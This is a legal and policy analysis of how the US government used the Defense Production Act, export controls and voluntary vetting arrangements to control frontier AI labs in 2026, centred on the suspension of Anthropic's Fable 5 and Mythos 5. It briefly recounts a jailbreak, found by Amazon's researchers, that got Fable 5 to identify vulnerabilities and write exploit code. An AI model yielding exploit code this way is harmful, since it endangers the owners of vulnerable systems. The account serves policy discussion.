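Title III lets the president use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand the production of things the military needs. In October 2026 President Trump announced up to $150 million for American refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Two weeks later he declared energy shortfalls a risk to national defense (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). A lab could turn such money down, and $150 million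 would hardly tempt one with billions in revenue. But the Pentagon has requested about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for 2027, mainly for chemicals, minerals and munitions (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). That would be enough to pay for large data centres if officials chose to spend it on them.

Title VII includes the power to demand records, reports and sworn testimony, and it is the only part of the Act that a president has used on the leading labs as a group. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, safety tests and model weights. The order applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold China later put in its draft export catalogue. The companies had to give the Commerce Department their test results but did not yet have to meet a common testing standard,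 according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). Republicans called the requirement an overreach. No lab is known to have challenged it in court, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### Section 708 and agreements between competitors

Antitrust law can punish competitors for dividing up work or agreeing to hold back products. Section 708, also in Title VII, lets the government sponsor an agreement among competitors and gives the participants some protection from antitrust liability.

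The U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs* requires the president to find that circumstances may directly threaten national defence, or the programmes that prepare for it, before officials can invite companies to negotiate an agreement. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) help to develop and monitor the agreement. The FTC gives the example of shipping companies that promise to make vessels available to the military in an emergency. A company that follows the agreement gains a defence against antitrust suits, but not complete immunity. The defence applies only if the government authorised and actively supervised the agreement, and the company must prove that it qualifies.

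During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used Section 708 to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) notes that "national defense" in the Act includes preparing for and recovering from national emergencies, so an agreement does not have to involve weapons.

Trump made the required finding on 11 June 2026, in a memorandum to Hegseth about the defense industry's limited capacity and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The finding was intended for munitions, and no AI lab is known to have joined an agreement under it.

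### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the Act is temporary. As of early December 2026, its temporary provisions are in force until 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). Congress set this new expiry date in a stopgap spending law that took effect in early September, as reported in GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Section 708 is permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

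Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times but has let it lapse at least twice in the last 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. During a lapse, agencies cannot award new contracts with priority ratings, though companies must still perform the existing ones. The law firm Haynes Boone says agencies can arguably place new orders under some of those contracts.

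Congress may narrow the Act at its next long-term renewal. After Hegseth's threat, the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Seven weeks later, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but limit Title I's priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. It is unclear whether the Anthropic dispute influenced the vote. The limit might not restrain a determined president much, since presidents often declare national emergencies and keep many in force for years.

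### An order to serve the military first

Title I of the Defense Production Act clearly allows the Pentagon to order OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer its requests before those of any other customer. Rozenshtein notes that this power is well established and that the government regularly uses priority orders to buy software and computing services. Officials could send the same order to every American lab at the same time. Section 707 would also stop the labs from charging the military more than comparable customers or giving it worse terms.

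The order would change little while the labs had enough computing power for everyone. It would matter more during a shortage, or if the military wanted a model that a lab had not released. However, the Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. An internal research model seems to fit that description. The department can override this exception, but it would have to do so expressly, and the lab could then argue that the order went beyond the Act.

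### An order to remove a model's restrictions

The legal arguments are more evenly balanced if the government wants Claude without Anthropic's rules on its use. The government could argue that the product is the same because the weights are, and that only the terms of sale have changed. The regulations let a supplier reject a buyer who will not accept its "regularly established terms of sale", but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Officials could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president set conditions.

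Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell anyone a version without them. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, said neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power slightly favoured the government. Anthropic's conduct supports both sides. It had already written looser terms for the military, which makes its restrictions look negotiable. But those terms had always included the two prohibitions that Hegseth wanted to remove.

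If a court decided that Claude without restrictions was a new product, the government would have to show that the Act lets it order things a company does not already make. Homeland Security and its emergency management agency think the Act does. Baker disagrees and argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to grant that power. The regulations partly support him, because by default a company may reject an order for an item it does not supply. Courts also apply the major questions doctrine, which makes them sceptical when the executive claims a vast power based on vague wording. Rozenshtein pointed out that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

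An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend. The government's best textual argument is that the DPA's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, which could cover retraining. A company could cite the FBI's attempt to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In a related case in New York, a magistrate judge refused the government's request because it sought authority that Congress had chosen not to grant. The government would have a better case under the DPA, which expressly allows some compulsion, than the FBI had under the All Writs Act. But judges could still be unwilling to make a company build something that conflicts with its own product.

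Bullock expected a lab that received such an order to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend it within days. That would work well for a change to a contract, which a judge can reverse, but less well for retraining, because the military could keep a model the lab had already delivered.

The government may not need to win in court. Baker observes that officials can sometimes get what they want in talks simply because the power might exist, though this did not work on Anthropic.

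### An order to pool computing power, weights and staff

A government that wanted one large AI project might try to combine several labs' resources. Title I covers some of these resources much better than others.

Computing power is the easiest resource to pool. The Act's definition of facilities includes buildings and services related to their use, so a data centre plausibly qualifies, and officials could order its owner to divert capacity to a government project. Many labs rent much of their computing power, so a few orders to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other cloud companies could redirect a large share of it. Congress let the president allocate facilities to whatever extent he considers necessary, so a lab would find little support in the text for objecting that the allocation power was meant for shortages of ordinary goods, not for handing one company's capacity to a competitor for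 years.

It is more doubtful that the government could use Title I to obtain model weights. The Act's definition of materials includes products and related technical information, which could cover weights. The government could order a lab to accept a contract licensing its weights to a joint project. The lab would answer that it has never offered its weights to a competitor, so the order is for a product it does not sell. It could also argue that officials were really trying to requisition its property. Title II of the original Act gave the government that power, but Congress let it expire in 1953, so a judge would have good reason to doubt that Title I also provides it.

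Staff are the hardest resource to pool, because Section 101(a) excludes "contracts of employment" from priority orders. The president could order Anthropic to perform a defense contract but could not use this power to assign its engineers to OpenAI. Title VII provides for a reserve of industry executives who can enter government service, but only as volunteers.

Officials could force labs to share data centres more easily than they could force the labs to merge. If the companies agree, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is a more promising route to a joint project. They could share research, divide up work or postpone a dangerous release under government supervision, with less fear of antitrust suits. A president could encourage them with contracts and computing power, or threaten companies that stayed out. The agreement would be legally voluntary, but a company under enough pressure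 might feel it had no choice.

### Three other emergency statutes

Three other laws are often mentioned as ways to control AI companies. Each is better suited to restraint than to compulsion.

| | When it applies | What the president or an agency could do to a lab | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), 1977 | National emergency over a threat from abroad | Block foreign investors, customers or suppliers | Does not reach purely domestic business |
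| Section 706 of the Communications Act, 1934 | War or threat of war for wired networks; any national emergency for radio | Close or take control of communications facilities | May not cover computers that train models |
| Invention Secrecy Act, 1951 | A patent application that could harm national security if published | Forbid the applicant to disclose the invention | Labs can avoid it by not seeking a patent |

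IEEPA has the widest practical use of the three because it lets the president regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Biden administration relied on it for a draft rule covering American cloud companies that rent servers to foreign AI developers, a rule Boak also mentions. Such an order could apply to every lab at once. But Congress exempted the exchange of "informational materials", which helped TikTok defeat Trump's restrictions in court in 2020. A lab might argue that the exemption also covers its model weights or its chatbot's answers.

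In wartime, a president might try to use Section 706 of the Communications Act to disconnect a lab's service from the public. The Act defines wire communication broadly enough to include equipment and services that support transmission, so a data centre's network connections could fall within it. It is much less clear that the president could take over the chips inside the data centre, and Section 706 does not mention training models or forcing staff to work. The government would also owe compensation for using private facilities.

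Invention secrecy orders are common, with about 6,000 in force in recent years. They would do little to control a frontier lab, because labs usually keep their best training methods secret rather than patent them.

### The steel mills and the limits of presidential power

A president facing a crisis might try to act without any of these statutes. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The DPA then included a seizure power, but the government considered its procedure too slow and relied on the president's constitutional authority instead. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The mills went back to their owners, and the steelworkers struck for 53 days.

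Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion became the usual test for presidential power. He described three situations:

1. The president acts with Congress's express or implied permission, and his power is at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, and the outcome may depend on events as much as on law.
3. The president acts against Congress's expressed or implied will, and his power is at its lowest.

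An order to serve the military first belongs in the first category. An order to retrain a model could fall into the first or second, depending on how a court reads Title I. Seizing a lab's weights would probably fall into the third, because Congress let a general power to requisition property for defense expire. Congress could change this quickly by passing a new law, as it did in 2008 to protect the phone companies.

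Even with a valid law behind it, the government must pay for property it takes. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so secret model weights probably can too. The bill could be enormous. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, while the DPA Fund may normally carry over only $750 million in uncommitted money each year:

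$380 billion ÷ $0.75 billion ≈ 500.

A court might value a lab's weights at only a fraction of the company's worth, but the government would probably still need Congress to provide the money. The right to compensation does not usually stop the government from taking the weights, so a lab could lose exclusive control of them and then spend years arguing about the price.

The First Amendment might offer stronger protection because it can block an order altogether. If choosing how a model responds is an editorial decision, forcing Anthropic to remove its safeguards would make the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far the principle extends. The argument is stronger against an order to retrain a model than against an order to supply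 computing power, which would not dictate the model's answers.

No order can stop employees from quitting. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. A president who took over a lab could face a similar revolt. But Microsoft had offered Altman's supporters jobs. Dissenters would have fewer places to go if every large American lab had received the same order, and in a war some employees might support the government.

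### The forecast of soft nationalization

In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), the research organisation Convergence Analysis predicted that the US government would gradually gain control of the labs through regulation, oversight and other policy tools as AI became more important to national security. It thought the government would probably not take ownership of them.

So far this forecast has been more accurate than one of outright nationalisation. The government has threatened Anthropic under the DPA, restricted the company's newest models through export controls, and begun vetting new models from all the leading labs. It has not seized or merged any of them, and Trump's talk of equity stakes has not given it control of one.

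Control has not grown as steadily as the forecast implied. Trump revoked the reporting requirement five months after Convergence Analysis published the forecast, removing one of the few legal powers that had applied to the whole industry. The Pentagon then tried to get what it wanted through contracts and threats, and a judge struck down much of what it did. The forecast is also hard to disprove, because almost any increase in government influence short of ownership could count as soft nationalisation. It would be more useful if it specified which powers the government would use and whether the labs would obey. How the labs would respond to the DPA's strongest power is still unknown, because Hegseth never issued the order.

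## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, issued an order to Anthropic under export control law, and within five hours the company had switched off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. The US government had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing software flaws. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought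 no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking the new safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, but the company expected that someone eventually would find one.

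Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a narrower jailbreak that week. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on 11 June during a White House call about something else, as Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026). Officials referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

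Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company learned in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and received no further details. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Amodei refused a request to fix the problem and that the administration then acted reluctantly (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could produce the same results. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

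### How one letter could impose a licence

The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restriction, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

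Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. His department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American technology from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

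That regulation lets the bureau impose a licence requirement on a company "individually by specific notice" (BIS). Lawyers call the notice an "is informed" letter. Congress also exempted export controls from the sections of administrative law that normally require an agency to publish a proposed rule and invite comments (U.S. Code), so Lutnick could act privately and within an afternoon.

The Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before it published a wider rule, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. The letter to Anthropic was much broader, since it covered a Canadian bank as well as a Chinese spy agency. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using the military intelligence regulation against every foreigner.

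The Act requires the government to consult across departments and give public notice before it identifies an emerging technology for control. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had skipped both steps (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

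### Why Americans lost access too

Export law also applies inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner there is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule covers people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, so it covered some of Anthropic's engineers.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and because the order took effect at once, serving anyone risked an illegal export. Americans therefore lost access to the models the order covered, without Lutnick having to forbid sales to them. Anthropic's older models stayed online. The same order would do less damage to a lab that already verified its customers' nationality, because that lab could keep serving Americans.

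### Is using a model an export?

Three days after the order, Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguished three things the government might want to control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. But Fable's weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks it a question, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected foreign employees who work with them directly.

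Some answers, such as instructions for building a hacking tool, might also count as controlled technology, which the regulations define to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items. This argument would support an order to block dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter also covered harmless requests from foreigners, such as help with a wedding speech.

Restricting all access has the weakest legal basis. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting a foreign customer use software over the internet is not an export if the customer does not receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over such access, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked that power.

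Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a reply the government might make, that access could amount to a slow release of the technology because it allows distillation, or copying a model through its answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. By the same reasoning, the risk of distillation probably shouldn't make access a deemed export.

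Charlie Bullock, who had also questioned the government's powers under the Defense Production Act, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein found the general legal framework plausible, but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, which relied on military intelligence.

### Anthropic's options for appeal

The letter explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, so more departments would have examined an application than had examined the restriction itself. The head of one of them, the defense secretary, had publicly celebrated the order.

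The export regulations also allow an appeal to the under secretary in charge of BIS, but the original decision normally stays in force during the appeal. Anthropic would have been asking the under secretary, Kessler, to overrule his superior, Lutnick.

Suing was harder than usual because the exemption for export controls also removes the ordinary right to have a court review an agency's action. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that officials had no power to issue it, but it can't make the easier claim that they acted unreasonably.

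One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, asking a federal court to cancel the directive. The company had built its product on Fable 5 and employed people in Canada. Its complaint argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute, among others, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government withdrew the restrictions a week later, so the court had little left to suspend.

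Anthropic had sued the Pentagon in March but chose to negotiate this time. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in its latest funding round, and it had filed confidentially to list its shares. With its best products offline, it probably could not wait for a judge to rule.

### Protest and negotiation

Within two days, on 14 June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, including people from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the administration to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking the models away would hurt American defenders while Chinese developers were only months behind (Ortutay, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic*, 2026). Academics joined the protest (Kelley, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s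 AI model*, 2026).

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met Commerce officials on 15 June. By the next day the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. By 18 June the two sides were discussing a deal that included a shared way of judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

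On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic said these were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained under export controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

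By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made four commitments to the government:

1. It would give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them.
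2. It would investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and tell officials about them.
3. It would set up teams for joint security research and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government work.
4. It would help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic said some of these commitments continued existing work, and it did not call them conditions. But in his letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited the company's promise to work with the government on standards and releases, so cooperation was at least part of the bargain. The order only restrained Anthropic, but it helped the government obtain staff time and computing power, which would have been much harder to demand outright.

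The government kept some say over Mythos 5 after withdrawing the licence requirement. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on which other American and foreign organisations could have it.

### Was the danger serious enough?

Officials had reason to be alarmed. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 made the same underlying model available to the public. The warning came from a company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little reason to exaggerate. A formal rule would have taken months, and anyone who learned the jailbreak could have used it in the meantime. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call".

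The technical evidence made public since then counts against the government's justification for the controls. Anthropic found that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions defenders normally ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who organised the open letter, had spoken to technical staff involved and also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)). According to Anthropic, the government's testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published an assessment explaining why the old safeguards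 justified an emergency.

Amazon's jailbreak also cannot explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations. Officials had a separate worry about who could use Mythos. They had approved 111 organisations for access to the original model, but Anthropic then added about 50 more, the Washington Post reported. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked, but the episode damaged trust, and the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report may therefore have given officials an opportunity to take control of access to Mythos. This would fit with the more dangerous model coming back first, for approved American organisations.

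The dispute with the Pentagon makes the government's motives harder to judge. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the export controls. But Hegseth wrote that events kept proving him right to have "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building", and the administration applied the label "radical Democrat" to a security researcher who had helped Anthropic assess Amazon's report. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level set by Mythos. Without a published standard, competitors could not check that claim or tell when their own models would reach that level.

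Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it wanted Congress to create a transparent process based on technical facts. Such a process would have given the company a reason for the order and a chance to answer. The quick repair supports the government's view that Anthropic could have done more on the Friday. The repair is weaker evidence that Anthropic had made a dangerous product safe, because the company had blocked one technique and expected people to find others.

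### Free speech and model weights

Courts faced a similar argument over encryption software in the 1990s, when the government required people to get an export licence before publishing encryption source code online. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that this was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before they did. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

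Model weights are harder to describe as speech than source code is. People write source code for other people to read as well as for computers to run, whereas weights are billions of numbers produced by training that mean little to a reader. But researchers need those numbers to study or adapt an open-weight model, and a licence requirement would prevent the developer from sharing them.

A court could accept that publishing weights is partly expression and still allow limits on what the model does. The government would then have to show that the limits address a serious danger without restricting much more speech than necessary. A rule against releasing models that can carry out major cyberattacks might pass that test. A rule that lets one official refuse permission until further notice, without stated criteria, would be much less likely to pass, because American courts have long distrusted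 speech licences that depend on an official's discretion.

Anthropic would not have been the best company to test this argument, because it keeps its weights secret. It could have argued that the order interfered with Fable's answers and with Americans' right to receive them. The export regulations also exempt software that is already widely available. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have used that exemption, although Fable's customers never received a copy of the model.

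A lab that publishes its weights has a stronger claim to both the exemption and First Amendment protection. American export law is therefore probably weakest against open release, the only kind that nobody can reverse. Under China's draft catalogue, by contrast, publishing an advanced model would count as an export and need a licence.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. It had shown the government what the model could do, and officials had asked for the restriction. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described the partners as government-approved. On 8 July, the press reported that OpenAI had clearance for a broad launch. The known restriction had lasted 12 days, and there was no public sign that OpenAI had received a letter or faced a licence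 requirement, as Anthropic had.

OpenAI may have agreed that the model was risky. A company that finds its new model unusually good at hacking has its own reasons to let defenders use it first, as Anthropic had done with Mythos in April. In the executive order of 2 June, the government had also asked labs to cooperate voluntarily before major releases, so such a request was not a complete surprise.

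But OpenAI's explanation suggests that it limited the release more out of caution about the government. It called the limited release a "short-term step" and "the strongest path to broader availability", as a company would if it had accepted limits to get permission. Altman complained about the government choosing his customers, and OpenAI said that such reviews were not sustainable. That spring, it had also sold the public GPT-5.5, which was as good at hacking as the original Mythos.

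OpenAI probably let officials influence its launch timing and customer list because it feared being treated like Anthropic, though it may also have shared some of their concern about the model. It had just watched a competitor lose its best products overnight, and a delay before launch is much less disruptive than a recall. One person familiar with the June order told Axios that it had created "a de-facto licensing regime". Kessler made a similar point in July, when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

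## US government vetting of new models from all the leading labs

By July 2026 the US government had taken one lab's newest models off the market and delayed another's launch. It was also building arrangements for the whole industry. Between June and October, six measures applied to several American labs at once. Of these, only the demands from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are known to rest on a legal power to compel.

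| Measure | What it asks of a lab | Who takes part | What happens to a lab that declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Up to 30 days' early access to the most capable models | Any developer that chooses to | No stated penalty |
| Gold Eagle, July | Reportedly, government approval of early-access partners | Anthropic and OpenAI | No stated penalty |
| Framework, August | Nearly finished closed models for review | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others | Unknown, because the text is secret |
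| Accord, 29 September | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Six companies | No legal penalty |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | Reports of rogue model behaviour, and immediate repairs | AI companies generally | One of its leaders has threatened export controls |
| FTC demands, summer to October | Documents and testimony | Anthropic, OpenAI and others | A court can order it to comply |

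### The executive order of 2 June

Some labs had agreed to early testing before the order. According to the accounting firm EY, the administration announced on 5 May that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, had voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to unreleased models.

President Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that he did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed version allows 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis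 by the lobbying firm BGR. The companies had therefore negotiated easier terms before anyone asked them to comply.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) use classified tests of hacking ability to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model still in development will qualify. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partners" receive the model, and chooses those partners together with officials.

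The 30-day period ends when the first outside organisations get the model, which is earlier than the public release that press accounts often give as the endpoint. If a lab gave the government the full 30 days and then gave hospitals and utilities another 30 to repair their systems, it would have to finish its model two months before the public could use it.

Trump's order also assures the industry that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot cite the order as authority to require a licence, but its general provisions preserve all of agencies' powers under other laws and deny companies any right to enforce the order in court. Ten days after the order, the commerce secretary used export control law to require a licence for two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic could not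 have used the clause to stop him.

### Gold Eagle and the choice of partners

The June order also called for a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies would coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The White House launched one, called Gold Eagle, in July. CNBC soon reported, citing unnamed sources, that under Gold Eagle labs would also need Washington's approval before bringing partners into a new model's launch, according to Quartz's account of the report.

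The requirement would cover two existing programmes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, which gives selected organisations access to its cybersecurity model. Until then the labs had decided for themselves which organisations got access, as The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* explains. They often included large corporate customers, so a government veto would affect the labs' sales as well as their security work. A bank or power company that wanted early access would also have a reason to stay on good terms with officials.

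A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The denial is consistent with much of what CNBC described, because a company could control the date of a launch while officials controlled who got access. The order only has developers "collaborate" with officials in choosing partners. But after the dispute over the organisations that Anthropic had added to its Mythos list, a lab would be unlikely to overrule an official's objection.

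Sacks thought the government was going too far. Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared in the same week as Gold Eagle, and he warned that getting bogged down in rules was "how you lose the AI race".

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework for early access. On 4 August they presented it at the White House to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the administration had no plans to publish the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that Google also attended and that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

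Outsiders know the framework's contents only from Nolan's sources and other press reports. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing said that officials had defined neither term. Labs are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the lab's employees have limited access.

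If that last detail is accurate, it could hurt labs more than any other part of the framework. Labs use their newest models to help develop the next ones, so a month without full access would slow research as well as sales. The provision would also let officials restrict a model the lab never meant to sell, provided the lab submitted it.

Smaller labs and those that publish their models' weights complained that they had little part in the process. Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, according to Nolan's source, and critics feared that a few dominant firms were shaping the rules for everyone. The framework does not appear to cover open-weight models. Some companies that work with these models did not know whether they could submit one, or what submitting it would mean. They worried that customers would choose closed models that seemed to have the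 government's approval.

The exclusion may also help these companies, since they can release a model without waiting to be vetted. So far their fear about customers has little basis, because buyers cannot look for government approval when the criteria are secret and the White House denies giving approvals. That would change if labs began to advertise that they had passed.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". The administration had still not published the framework in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists several unknowns, including whether participating labs may still share their models with foreign governments. The answer directly affects Britain, because Google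 promised the British AI Security Institute priority access to DeepMind's models.

### The accord of 29 September

Eight weeks after the August meeting, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia were at the meeting. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither is known to have been penalized.

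*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. The terms leave room for later federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, and the White House was considering whether to give them legal force.

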